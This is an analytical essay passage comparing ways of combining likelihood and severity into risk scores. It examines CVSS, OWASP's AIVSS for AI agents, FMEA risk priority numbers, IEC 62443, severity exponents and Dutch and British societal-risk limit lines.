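The leak is 32 times as exploitable, yet the sum ranks it lower, while the product would rank it far higher. CVSS 3.1 has a separate condition that sets the score to 0 if the impact is zero, but no such condition for exploitability, whose lowest value is about 0.1. A flaw that hardly anyone could exploit therefore keeps all its impact points.

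FIRST's working group had adjusted the constants so that the scores matched severity levels its members had given to real vulnerabilities. Critics still found the equation unintuitive and said the specification did not justify it. In 2022 the US standards agency NIST compared the equation's scores with those of the closest scoring systems that fully agreed with the maintainers' recorded opinions. The average difference was 0.13 points, well within the specification's 0.5-point tolerance. This is good evidence that a sum can reproduce a group of experts' judgments, but it leaves open whether flaws with higher scores go on to do more harm.

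Version 4.0, which according to NVD came out on 1 November 2023, drops the sum. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes how the working group sorted about 15 million possible descriptions of a flaw into 270 groups and asked experts to compare the groups in pairs. The working group turned their answers into a ranking with the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rank players from match results. Five members then chose boundaries between low, medium, high and critical, and the working group averaged their choices.

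The experts only had to say which of two flaws was more severe, so their answers did not depend on how severity levels were numbered. The gap between two Elo scores also predicts how often an expert would call the higher-ranked group more severe, whereas a sum of ratings has no such interpretation.

The new method still uses an average, but only to fine-tune a ranking that people have already made. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification gives each group of flaws a score from a lookup table, then lowers it slightly for flaws that are milder than the worst in their group. For each set of related metrics, a calculator works out how far the flaw lies towards the next group down, then subtracts the mean of these amounts from the group's score.

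In the guide, FIRST also stresses that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. FIRST considers a score that accounts for current threats and the user's own systems "much closer" to risk.

### AIVSS: a draft that averaged

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, is developing a scoring system called AIVSS for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals and use outside tools with some independence. An early draft, version 0.5 from 2025, averaged the CVSS score of the technical flaw with a score from 0 to 10 for the agent, based on ten features such as autonomy, memory and access to tools. It then multiplied the average by a threat factor, normally 0.97. OWASP said it deliberately weighted the two scores equally because it considered the flaw and its context equally important.

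Averaging often lowered scores that it was meant to raise. OWASP called the ten features "risk amplification factors", but in eight of its ten worked examples the final score was lower than the CVSS score, and in a ninth it was the same. In one example, an attacker has slipped code into a software library, and the code takes over the whole machine. The CVSS score is 9.3. The agent's features hardly matter to the attack, so they score 1.0, and the final score is 5.0, or "medium". The draft defended this as correctly moderating a very high score, but the machine's owner loses just as much whether or not the agent's features contribute to the attack.

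Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to 19 March 2026. In it, OWASP treats the CVSS score as a floor and lets the agent's features close part of the gap to 10:

score = CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (features / 10) × threat factor

A mitigation factor can then reduce the result by up to a third.

| Worked example | CVSS | Version 0.5 (average) | Version 0.8 (floor plus uplift) |
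|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised software library | 9.3 | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| Poisoned agent memory | 5.8 | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| Manipulated goals | 2.1 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

OWASP also raised the compromised library's features score from 1.0 to 6.5. This explains little of the change, because the new formula would still give 9.4 with the old features score.

Version 0.8 doesn't mention the earlier average or explain why OWASP dropped it. It justifies the new design by arguing that the same database flaw is worse in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor than in a passive reporting tool. Under the average, adding an agent to a system could lower the score, which is probably why OWASP abandoned it.

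The new formula also has a weakness, because it lacks the CVSS 3.1 rule that a flaw with no impact scores zero. A flaw with a CVSS score of 0, in an agent with every feature at its maximum, would score 9.7, compared with about 4.9 under the old average. OWASP describes the features as "force multipliers", but multiplying a score of zero would still give zero.

In version 0.8, OWASP also warns that differences between scores are not proportional to differences in real harm, and that users should not average scores across findings. They should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, because both are critical, but act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2, because it crosses from medium to high. This advice is sensible, but it also applies to the formula, which subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and takes a percentage of the remainder. That calculation assumes that the size of the gap between CVSS scores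 is meaningful. The bands also separate findings less than before. The earlier averages ran from 3.0 to 8.7, but seven of the ten worked examples are now critical, so by OWASP's advice a team should treat those seven as equal.

### The case for the mean

The spread of those scores was one of OWASP's original reasons for averaging. OWASP also liked that the formula was simple and transparent, and that the result stayed on the same 0 to 10 scale as the inputs. People can check an average in their heads and see what each input contributed.

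An average is also less sensitive to bad guesses. If an analyst puts a likelihood at 1% when it is really 0.1%, the product is ten times too high, while the average is off by less than 0.005. When most likelihoods are guesswork, this prevents one wild estimate from deciding the ranking. But a good estimate of a rare harm has just as little influence. If engineers cut the chance of an explosion from 1% to 0.1%, the average barely changes.

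Averaging and multiplying rank mid-scale risks in nearly the same order, because only the gap between likelihood and severity can make the two rankings differ. If every likelihood and severity on a list lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the product is at most 0.01 below the square of the average, so only risks with nearly equal scores can change places. For a 5% chance of the worst harm, the product is 0.23 below the square of the average, a difference larger than many of the scores being compared. The average is therefore a reasonable shortcut for lists without extreme risks, but those risks are part of the reason most registers exist.

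The average keeps unlikely catastrophes near the top of the list, which some teams may like, but it also raises the scores of frequent, trivial harms. A team that wants to see every catastrophe can sort by severity. This objection does not apply to adding ranks on matched logarithmic scales, because that amounts to multiplying likelihood by severity.

### How people rate risk

Another possible defence of averaging is that people naturally combine likelihood and severity by something like addition. Sommestad, Karlzén and colleagues (2016) tested this in *An empirical test of the perceived relationship between risk and the constituents*. Ten researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, half of them information security specialists, each rated 105 possible incidents, such as the theft of a USB stick holding five years of a scientist's work. They marked each incident's probability within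 ten years on a line from 0 to 100%, and its severity on a line from 0 to 10, where 10 was the worst incident on the list.

One to two weeks later, the same people rated the overall risk of each incident in two ways. They gave it a priority from 0 to 10, assuming they could remove risks for free, and they named the insurance premium they would pay to cover the incident. They did not know what the study was about.

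The team checked how well each person's probability and severity ratings predicted that person's risk ratings. A weighted sum of the two explained an average of 54.0% of the variance in priorities and 38.4% of the variance in premiums. Adding the product of probability and severity raised these figures by only 1.5 and 2.4 percentage points. The product made a statistically significant difference for three of the ten people on priorities and for two on premiums. Expertise and decision-making style made no detectable difference.

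The 54.0% that a weighted sum explains is not strong evidence against multiplication, because a product also rises with each of its factors. If someone multiplied perfectly, and the incidents were spread evenly and independently over both scales, a weighted sum would still explain 86% of the variance. Adding a product term would explain the other 14%, about a sixth as much as the sum. By that rough standard, the product term would add about 9 points to the 54.0 for a person who multiplied but gave noisy answers. The average gain was only 1.5 points, so most of the ten people probably were not multiplying. One of them may have been, with gains of 7.2 points on priorities and 8.2 on premiums.

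The respondents weren't averaging either. Severity was a significant predictor of priority for all ten, but probability was significant for only four. Sommestad and colleagues conclude that their respondents mostly treated severity as enough to judge the risk. The averaging rule gives likelihood and severity equal weight, whereas a fitted sum can give them any weights, and here the weight on likelihood was small.

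The result may not hold for other people or other risks. In a similar study in 2000, Neil Weinstein had 12 people rate 201 health risks and found a clear multiplicative pattern. The product of likelihood and severity alone explained about 90% of what the full model explained. Sommestad and colleagues compared the two studies and found no convincing explanation for the different results. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since pneumonia is easier to picture than spyware in an office network, but they noted that most respondents answered consistently when asked again.

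Even if everyone added, this would not make addition a sound way to set priorities. The study compared people's ratings only with their other ratings, not with actual incidents or losses. A person who ignores likelihood will pay too much to insure against remote disasters, and a formula based on that habit will repeat the mistake more consistently. Sommestad and colleagues concluded that because people don't multiply unaided, organisations should have them rate probability and severity separately and then multiply the two. They favour multiplication because a harm that is twice as likely, or twice as severe, costs twice as much on average.

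## Multiplying likelihood by severity

If likelihood is a probability and severity is an amount of money, their product is the expected loss, which is the average loss over many repetitions. A 2% chance per year of a fire that costs €500,000 has an expected loss of €10,000 a year. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, gives the unit as euros per year, which an average of likelihood and severity does not have.

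Most harms have several possible outcomes, so the expected loss is the sum of each outcome's probability times its loss. Suppose a warehouse has a 4% chance each year of a small fire (€10,000), a 0.9% chance of a serious one (€200,000) and a 0.1% chance of burning down (€5 million). The three products are €400, €1,800 and €5,000, so the expected loss is €7,200 a year, and the rarest outcome accounts for more than two thirds of it. A risk register with a single line for "fire" allows only one severity. Multiplying the 5% chance of any fire by the cost of a small one gives €500, and multiplying it by the worst case gives €250,000.

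### Many small losses

Expected loss is most useful to someone who faces many small, independent losses. A firm with 1,000 vans, each with a 5% chance per year of a €2,000 accident, should expect to lose €100,000 a year. The bill will be between €86,000 and €114,000 in about two years out of three, so the firm can budget for it. A 5% chance of losing one €2 million ship also has an expected loss of €100,000, but the owner will lose either nothing or €2 million.

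The vans' total loss is predictable because its expected value grows in proportion to the number of vans, while the typical deviation grows only with the square root of that number. This holds only if the losses are independent, which they are not when a hailstorm hits the whole car park. Extreme losses must also be rare enough. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) cites results that spreading investments does not help when returns have very heavy tails, where doubling the size of a loss cuts its probability by less than half. Such losses have no finite average for the product to estimate.

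### Splitting a risk into several lines

Expected losses add up, so the total doesn't depend on how finely an analyst divides the register. A risk with a likelihood of 0.5 and a severity of 0.6 adds 0.3 to the total whether the analyst lists it once, splits it into ten causes with the same severity and a likelihood of 0.05 each, or splits it among ten departments that would each bear a tenth of the loss from the same event.

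| Rule | One line | Total of ten causes | Total of ten departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.55 | 3.25 | 2.80 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Quadratic form | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.018 |

Only the product gives the same total however the risk is split. The quadratic form's total stays the same when the risk is split by cause, but falls by nine tenths when the loss is divided among departments. The likelihoods of the ten causes add up to 0.5 if they are expected numbers of events, or if no two causes can occur together. If they are probabilities of independent causes, the chance of at least one event is 40%.

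The individual lines do change, though. Each of the ten now scores 0.03, so a team that acts only on scores above 0.1 would deal with the single risk but ignore all ten parts. The team can avoid this by adding up related lines before applying the threshold, or by setting the threshold according to the number of lines. Aviation takes the second approach. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes a target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours. An aircraft with 300 such conditions could meet the limit for each one and still miss the overall target by a factor of three.

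### Where expected loss misleads

An average over many years is of little use to a firm that a single loss would bankrupt. Suppose a firm has €1 million and a 1% chance each year of losing all of it. The expected loss is €10,000 a year, so if the firm relied only on the product, it would turn down insurance costing €15,000 a year. Without insurance, it has a 40% chance of going bankrupt within 50 years.

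*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) deals with such "ruin" problems, which could cause losses nobody can recover from. It argues that repeated exposure makes ruin almost certain, however small the chance each time, and that precaution should therefore be decisive when the harm would be irreversible and society-wide. For other harms, policymakers can weigh precaution against other considerations. The argument is strong when the yearly chance of ruin is 1%, because the odds become even after 69 years. At one in a billion a year, that takes about 690 million years, so the size of the probability still matters.

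The product also hides uncertainty about the probability. Suppose a new type of pump fails either once in ten years or once in 1,000, and engineers consider both equally plausible. The average is 0.0505 failures a year, and the expected loss for one pump is the same as if engineers knew that to be the true rate. In a plant with 100 pumps, a known rate of 0.0505 would mean about five failures a year. The new pumps will instead fail either about ten times a year or about once in ten years, because the same unknown rate applies to all of them. A test to find the true rate could be worth a lot of money, but the product doesn't reflect that.

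Multiplying average likelihood by average severity also gives the wrong expected loss when the two rise and fall together. Suppose that in dry years a river has a 1% chance of a flood costing €1 million, and in wet years a 19% chance of one costing €10 million. If half of all years are wet, the average likelihood is 10% and the average cost is €5.5 million. Their product is €550,000, but the true expected loss is €955,000 a year. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised a three-factor formula that US agencies used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure against terrorists, partly because such limitations can undermine decisions about allocating resources.

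A single severity figure can hide most of the loss as well, as with the warehouse. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, divide the expected loss from events above some threshold *K* into two parts:

expected loss above *K* = *K* × P(*K*) + ∫ P(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* to infinity

Here P(*x*) is the chance of a loss greater than *x*. The first part is the figure in a register that multiplies the chance of a large loss by the size at which a loss counts as large. The second part accounts for the amount by which actual losses exceed that size. Suppose the chance of losing more than *x* million euros is 1/*x*^1.5, for *x* of 1 or more, and a loss counts as large above €10 million. The chance of a large loss is then 3.2%. The first part is about €316,000 and the second is about €632,000, so the register's figure is only a third of the total.

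### Kaplan and Garrick's alternative

Some of these problems come from expressing a risk as one number. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) calls the phrase "risk is probability times consequence" misleading. The paper argues that, for a single scenario, the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, which are "clearly not the same thing at all". For several scenarios, it reduces the risk to its mean. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence.

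In their definition, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario forms a triplet with its likelihood and consequence, and the risk is the complete set of triplets. To draw the risk as a curve, an analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting with the worst. The curve shows the chance of at least a given amount of damage.

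Suppose plant 1 has a 50% chance per year of losing €10,000 and a 10% chance of losing €50,000, while plant 2 has a 10% chance of losing €10,000 and a 0.9% chance of losing €1 million. Both have an expected loss of €10,000 a year.

| Damage of at least | Plant 1 | Plant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | 60% | 10.9% |
| €50,000 | 10% | 0.9% |
| €1 million | 0% | 0.9% |

Kaplan and Garrick also covered uncertain probabilities, by drawing a family of curves instead of one. The analyst is 90% confident that the true frequency is no higher than the 90% curve. The pumps above would produce two curves far apart. Kaplan and Garrick added a category called "other" to the list of scenarios, for dangers that nobody has thought of. They proposed estimating its frequency from the fact that no such scenario has happened yet, since any that had would already be on the list.

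Their objection is right about what the product leaves out, but someone who insures thousands of plants of each kind could still reasonably treat plants 1 and 2 alike. The alternative also has a drawback, because when two curves cross, as these do, neither risk is plainly larger. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that an analyst could assign a disutility to each level of damage and take the average, though with "a great loss of information". They thought it might be better to show people the curves for two designs and ask whether the safer one was worth the extra money. That is practical for two designs but much less so for a national register of 95 risks, which somebody eventually has to rank.

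### Products of ranks

Most risk registers multiply ranks, so the result isn't an expected loss. Arithmetic on ranks is a problem because they give only an order, and the products also bunch together. A grid with five levels of likelihood and five of severity has 25 cells but only 14 distinct products: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15, 16, 20 and 25. A score of 12 is higher than the scores in 17 of the 25 cells, even though it is near the middle of the scale.

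Engineers use a three-factor version in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method of listing the ways a product or process could fail. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection, where 10 means hardest to detect. They multiply the three ratings to get the risk priority number (RPN), which ranges from 1 to 1,000, and start with the failures that have the highest numbers.

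The three ratings can combine in 1,000 ways but produce only 120 different products. None lies between 901 and 999 (*Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste*, 2018). Some values, such as 60, 72 and 120, each come from 24 different combinations (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, 2019).

Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, described two problems that both score 360, which is higher than the scores of 862 of the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings. By the car industry's own criteria, one is a safety hazard that would occur without warning in about one vehicle in three, but that engineers would have a fairly good chance of catching before production (10 × 9 × 4). The other is a flaw in fit and finish that would affect as many vehicles and that nobody could catch at the design stage (4 × 9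 × 10). One of Wheeler's clients had cut the scale to four levels, numbered 1, 3, 6 and 9, but the 64 possible combinations still produced only 16 values.

Bowles set out the standard critique at a reliability conference in 2003. The journal version, *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective" and lists four problems: it treats ranks as quantities, its scale has gaps, very different failures can get the same number, and the effect of a small change in one rank depends on the other ranks. Ciani and colleagues illustrate the last problem with an example in which one extra point of severity adds 64 to the RPN if occurrence and detection are both 8, but only 1 if both are 1.

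The gaps and the ties matter less than the other two problems. Equally large risks should tie, as their expected losses do. Since 2018, the international FMEA standard, IEC 60812, has included an alternative that adds the three ranks when their scales are logarithmic. If those scales are matched, failures with the same sum carry the same risk, so the ties do no harm. Ciani and colleagues, however, see the alternative's main drawback as its having only 28 possible values, one of which arises from 75 combinations.

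Krisper objects that better detection can cut the RPN drastically without reducing the hazard itself. Detection doesn't make a hazard less severe, but harm becomes less likely if staff catch the failure in time to stop it, so the detection rating belongs with likelihood. Two of the RPN's three factors then describe likelihood and only one describes severity.

Because the number has no unit, there is also no natural point at which it becomes too high. *FMEA Based Risk Assessment of Component Failure Modes in Industrial Radiography*, a 2016 study of equipment that inspects materials with radiation, found no clear limit for an acceptable RPN in the literature, so the team set its own limits based on experience and what it had read.

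### A draft security standard

The choice of such limits matters in practice when a standard turns scores into requirements. IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the IT security of industrial control systems. An August 2015 draft of part 3-2 contained a worked method for deciding how much protection a system needs. Braband (2016) criticised the method in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*. The draft labelled it an example, but Braband, who worked at Siemens, thought its drafters meant it at least as a blueprint.

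The method has three steps. First, the analyst multiplies likelihood by impact, both rated from 1 to 5, to get a risk *R*. Next, the analyst divides *R* by 4, which the draft treats as the tolerable risk, to get a "cyber security risk reduction factor". Finally, the analyst subtracts a quarter, rounds down and caps the result at 4:

target security level = the smaller of 4 and ⌊*R*/4 − 1/4⌋

| Risk score *R* | Target security level | Cells of the grid |
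|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 1 | 6 |
| 9, 10, 12 | 2 | 5 |
| 15, 16 | 3 | 3 |
| 20, 25 | 4 | 3 |

The draft gave no reason for choosing 4 as the tolerable risk. Choosing 5 instead, with the rest of the formula unchanged, would have lowered 12 of the 25 cells by one level. Braband also noted that 8 and 9 fall on different sides of a boundary, while 9 and 10 get the same treatment. He considered level 0, which means no protection, unacceptable for safety-related systems because any such system needs protection at least against accidental misuse.

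The formula also ignores what the levels mean. Elsewhere in the series, level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations, and level 4 against skilled, highly motivated attackers with extensive resources. A remote chance of a critical attack scores 5 and gets level 1, the same as a trivial attack that is certain to happen, even though the most capable attackers may well be behind a rare and devastating attack. The series also sets a separate level for each of seven kinds of requirement, such as access control and confidentiality, but the formula produces only one number. Applying that number to all seven would often demand far too much, because some of them, such as confidentiality, matter little in many industrial systems.

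Braband then asked whether multiplying could work if the ranks did stand for numerical values. He required that similar risks get the same score and that risks with the same score be similar. In an example with values typical of published standards, multiplication met neither requirement, and some risks with the same score differed by a factor of almost a thousand.

For example, on three scales from 1 to 10, the ratings 1, 10 and 10 have a product of 100, and so do 4, 5 and 5. Their sums are 21 and 14, so if the scales are logarithmic and a step means the same factor on each, the first risk is seven steps above the second. That makes it about 600 times as large if each step multiplies the underlying quantity by 2.5, and about 1,000 times as large if the factor is 2.7.

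Braband proposed keeping the grid and dropping the multiplication. An analyst would start every system at level 1 for all seven requirements and place each threat on the grid. For example, if a threat landed in an unacceptable cell because of weak authentication, the analyst would raise only the levels that deal with authentication and then reassess every threat. This ties the protection to a specific weakness, which the formula can't do. It also assumes that the organisation has already agreed on a grid and decided which cells are acceptable.

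### Using the number anyway

Particle-therapy specialists knew of these objections when they wrote a June 2026 report that relies on the RPN. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* compares three ways of checking a patient's proton treatment plan: measuring the beam with detectors, analysing the machine's log files, and recalculating the dose independently. Experts from five centres rated 44 possible failures, first with no checks and then with each type of check. The sum of the RPNs was 40.3% lower with log-file analysis, 34.7% lower with measurement and 8.5% lower with recalculation.

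An appendix lists weaknesses of the risk priority number (RPN), including that it does arithmetic on ranks and can give different risks the same score. Errors in the three ratings compound when a team multiplies them, and the working group cites a study in which RPNs varied by a factor of ten. Raters also find it hard to separate occurrence from detection because they disagree about when somebody has caught an error "in time". For these reasons, the working group rejects fixed limits for an acceptable RPN and comparisons of raw RPNs between hospitals.

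It kept the RPN for "pragmatic continuity" with earlier guidance from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, but only for comparing checks on the same workflow, with the same scoring and the same starting point. It advises readers to look at overall patterns, not at single failures. This avoids the question of which RPN is acceptable. Raters who are consistently too strict may also distort a comparison less than they distort an absolute figure.

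A percentage reduction in RPN still depends on how the levels are numbered. On the report's own detection scale, rank 3 means that 0.5% of failures go unnoticed, rank 7 means 10%, and rank 10 means more than 20%. Suppose two errors are equally frequent and equally severe. One check lowers the detection rank of the first error from 7 to 3, and another lowers that of the second from 10 to 7. The first check reduces the RPN more because it lowers the rank by four instead of three. But it cuts the share of unnoticed errors by 9.5 percentage points, while the second cuts it by more than 10.

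The scales can also rank individual failures in the wrong order. If two errors both have severity 8, one with occurrence 9 and detection 1 has an RPN of 72, and one with occurrence 1 and detection 8 has an RPN of 64. On these scales, the first occurs and goes unnoticed at most five times in a million treatments and the second 15 times.

The gap between 40.3% and 34.7% is therefore too small to show which of the two leading checks is better, although the gap to 8.5% is harder to dismiss. The working group warns against using the ranking to pick a single best check and recommends combining the checks. It also acknowledges that the occurrence and detection scales are highly non-linear and that an exponential formula was possible, but it kept multiplication "for consistency and convenience". The scales already give percentages for occurrence and detection, so the group could have multiplied those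 percentages to estimate how often an error reaches a patient. Severity would then have been the only factor without a unit.

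## Giving severity extra weight

Under the product rule, a 1% chance of losing €1 million scores the same as a 10% chance of losing €100,000. An analyst who considers the first worse can choose a severity exponent *a* above 1 in the formula *l* × *s*ᵃ. Any positive exponent passes the unit test, so the analyst needs some other reason to choose 2 over 1 or 1.5.

One question is enough to find out which exponent a panel has in mind. If one harm is ten times as severe as another, how many times rarer must it be for the two to be equally serious? The exponent is the base-10 logarithm of the answer, so an answer of 10 means an exponent of 1, 30 means about 1.5, and 100 means 2.

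### When a loss hurts more than proportionally

The usual argument for an exponent above 1 on severity is that harm can grow faster than the loss. Economists call the harm a loss does to whoever bears it its disutility. Expected disutility is the probability of each loss times its disutility, summed over the possible losses. If disutility grows with the square of the loss, the expected disutility of a risk with a single outcome is proportional to the probability times the square of the loss, which is the quadratic form.

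Whether disutility grows that fast depends on how much the person has to lose. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that every halving of wealth hurts equally. On that assumption, a household with €100,000 has these disutilities:

| Loss | Disutility | Exponent between this loss and the one above |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 0.010 | |
| €10,000 | 0.105 | 1.02 |
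| €50,000 | 0.693 | 1.17 |
| €90,000 | 2.303 | 2.04 |
| €99,000 | 4.605 | 7.27 |

No single exponent fits the whole table. The product rule is almost exactly right for losses up to about a tenth of the household's wealth. An exponent of 2 fits losses between half and nine tenths of its wealth, and the exponent then rises without limit as the household approaches ruin. For an insurance company, the same €90,000 loss would be a small share of its wealth, so the exponent would be about 1.

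### Variance

The quadratic form is also close to the variance, the standard measure of how widely results scatter around their average. If an event has probability *p* and costs *s*, the average squared loss is *ps*² and the square of the average loss is *p*²*s*². The variance is the difference:

variance = *ps*² − *p*²*s*² = *p*(1 − *p*)*s*²

For rare events, 1 − *p* is almost 1, so the variance is almost *ps*². The quadratic form is 1% higher than the variance at a probability of 1%, twice the variance at 50%, and ten times the variance at 90%. For the four invented risks in the first section, the quadratic form gives the order D, B, E, A, while the variance gives D, E, B, A. B's 60% likelihood makes its loss fairly predictable, and only the variance takes that into account.

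The score *l* × *s*² exactly equals the variance of the year's total loss when *l* is the expected number of events and the events happen at random, however frequent they are. The variances of independent risks add up, so a firm deciding how much cash to hold for bad years can use this score to see which risks contribute most to the variance of its total loss. It still has to budget for the average loss separately, because a €1 million loss that is certain to happen has a variance of zero.

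A Dutch committee on flood defences, known by its initials TAW, proposed a criterion that uses both the average and the scatter. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of the same engineering textbook that defines expected loss, the criterion for a whole country is:

average deaths per year + 3 × standard deviation ≤ 100 × policy factor

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The policy factor runs from 100 for mountain climbing, which people choose for their own benefit, down to 0.01 for living near a factory or a petrol station that sells liquefied gas.

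TU Delft compares a system that has a 1% chance per year of killing one person with a system that has a 0.01% chance per year of killing 100. Both kill 0.01 people a year on average. The standard deviation is about 0.1 for the first and 1.0 for the second. (The textbook's table gives 0.0099 for the first, which is its variance.) The committee's formula gives 0.31 for the first system and 3.01 for the second, so the second scores about ten times as high, although the product rule scores them equally.

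### The break-even exponent

When a rare severe risk competes with a frequent mild one, there is always one exponent at which they tie. Let the rare risk have likelihood *p*₁ and severity *s*₁, and the frequent one *p*₂ and *s*₂. They tie when *p*₁ × *s*₁ᵃ = *p*₂ × *s*₂ᵃ, and taking logarithms gives the break-even exponent:

*a* = ln(*p*₂/*p*₁) / ln(*s*₁/*s*₂)

A 10% chance of losing €400,000 is one-fifth as likely as a 50% chance of losing €100,000, but the loss is four times as severe. If the score multiplies likelihood by severity raised to an exponent, the two risks tie when the exponent is ln 5 / ln 4, or about 1.16. Any higher exponent ranks the larger loss first, so severity needs only slightly more weight than in the plain product. If the larger loss had a 5% chance instead of 10%, the break-even exponent would be about 1.66.

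The four invented risks have likelihoods and severities of 0.9 and 0.1 for A, 0.6 and 0.3 for B, 0.2 and 0.6 for D, and 0.05 and 1.0 for E. Applying the formula to each pair gives every point at which their order changes.

| Severity exponent | Ranking | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 to 1.26 | B, D, A, E | |
| 1.26 to 1.58 | B, D, E, A | E overtakes A |
| 1.58 to 2.06 | D, B, E, A | D overtakes B |
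| 2.06 to 2.71 | D, E, B, A | E overtakes B |
| above 2.71 | E, D, B, A | E overtakes D |

A panel that can only place its exponent between 1.6 and 2 can still be confident in this ranking, but one choosing between 2 and 2.5 would have to think harder about how to rank B and E. Reporting the break-even exponent also shifts the discussion from the formula to how much worse a large harm is.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

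Regulators of chemical plants must decide whether 100 deaths in one accident are worse than 100 deaths in separate accidents. They usually plot the yearly frequency of accidents with *N* or more deaths, a curve like Kaplan and Garrick's, and compare it with a limit line. The TU Delft textbook gives the line's general formula as C/*N*ᵅ, where α sets its steepness. With α = 1, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, which the textbook calls risk neutral. With α = 2, they must be a hundred times rarer, which it calls risk averse. If an installation can have only one size of accident, these lines are the equal-risk lines of the product rule and the quadratic form, respectively.

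The Dutch line for industrial installations is 0.001/*N*² per year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) instead starts from a single point, treating accidents with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if their probability exceeds one in 5,000 a year. A risk-neutral line through that point is 0.01/*N*, because 50/5,000 is 0.01.

| Deaths in one accident | Dutch line | British line | British divided by Dutch |
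|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year | 100 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion a year | 1 in 100,000 a year | 10,000 |

The last column overstates how much stricter the Netherlands is, because the two lines serve different purposes. The British line marks the top of a middle region. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a company whose risk is above the line must act "almost irrespective of cost". Within the region, the company must still show that it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

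The Dutch line is only a reference value. *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (2023), a permit policy of Provincie Zuid-Holland (South Holland), traces this to a minister's 1993 definition. If an installation exceeds the line, the province recalculates the risk, first without the workers at certain neighbouring hazardous sites, then with additional safety measures. If the risk is still too high, the provincial executive decides whether to accept it.

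The line also now has less force in Dutch law. National law stopped requiring this kind of calculation on 1 January 2024. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Beleidsregels externe veiligheid conform de Omgevingswet* (2023) says the province is keeping both the calculation and the line because it is densely populated and heavily industrialised. It adds that the executive has rarely, if ever, had to make the final decision.

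The square in the Dutch line can be derived from the flood committee's criterion. Suppose a country has 1,000 independent sites, each with a probability *p* per year of an accident that kills *n* people. The standard deviation of the national death toll is about *n* × √(1,000*p*). The average is small by comparison when *n* is large, so it can be ignored. If the policy factor is 0.03, the criterion becomes:

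3 × *n* × √(1,000*p*) ≤ 3, which means *p* ≤ 0.001/*n*²

TU Delft notes that these values reproduce the Dutch line. The line is therefore consistent with a limit on the scatter of national deaths, although it could have been set for other reasons. The limit for one site also depends on how many sites there are, so with 4,000 sites, each would be allowed a quarter of the frequency.

### What an exponent of 2 costs in lives

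With an exponent of 2, an accident that kills 100 people scores 100² = 10,000, and one that kills ten scores 10² = 100. A hundred of the smaller accidents therefore have the same total score as the large one, but they kill 1,000 people. A regulator who follows the quadratic form would be indifferent between preventing the large accident and preventing the hundred smaller ones, although preventing the smaller ones would save 900 more lives.

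Supporters of aversion can reply that deaths are not the only harm. A disaster that kills 1,000 people in one town also overwhelms its hospitals and may leave it without a functioning community, and the stated purpose of South Holland's policy is to prevent social disruption. This is a reasonable argument for counting the disruption, but it is not a reason to use a square in particular.

*How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on Dutch safety policy, points out that the country's industrial criteria give extra weight to large death tolls, while its cost-benefit analyses for flood defences value every death equally. The thesis defends having different criteria, arguing that calls for uniform ones confuse equity with efficiency.

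British regulators also apply some aversion, although their line has none. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance that judgments about whether a safety measure costs grossly more than it is worth should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". That guidance sets no exponent, so an inspector decides case by case how much extra to demand.

### Does the number of deaths measure the harm?

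In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) reviewed several empirical studies and found too little justification for modeling an accident's effect on society with any function of the number of deaths *N*, including *N*ᵃ. One reason is that accidents are signals of future trouble. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody directly, so *N*ᵃ is zero for any positive exponent, but it damaged the whole American nuclear industry. A bus crash that kills 30 people may change very little, because people already know that buses crash.

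This is a good reason to doubt that the exponent describes how society reacts. It is a weaker reason not to use the exponent for setting limits, because a regulator has to set them before any accident happens and can estimate deaths far more easily than signals. An analyst could also include wider consequences, such as plant closures and evacuations, in the severity figure. But there would then be less reason to raise severity to a higher power, since the extra weight would count those consequences twice.

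### Inconsistent verdicts from limit lines

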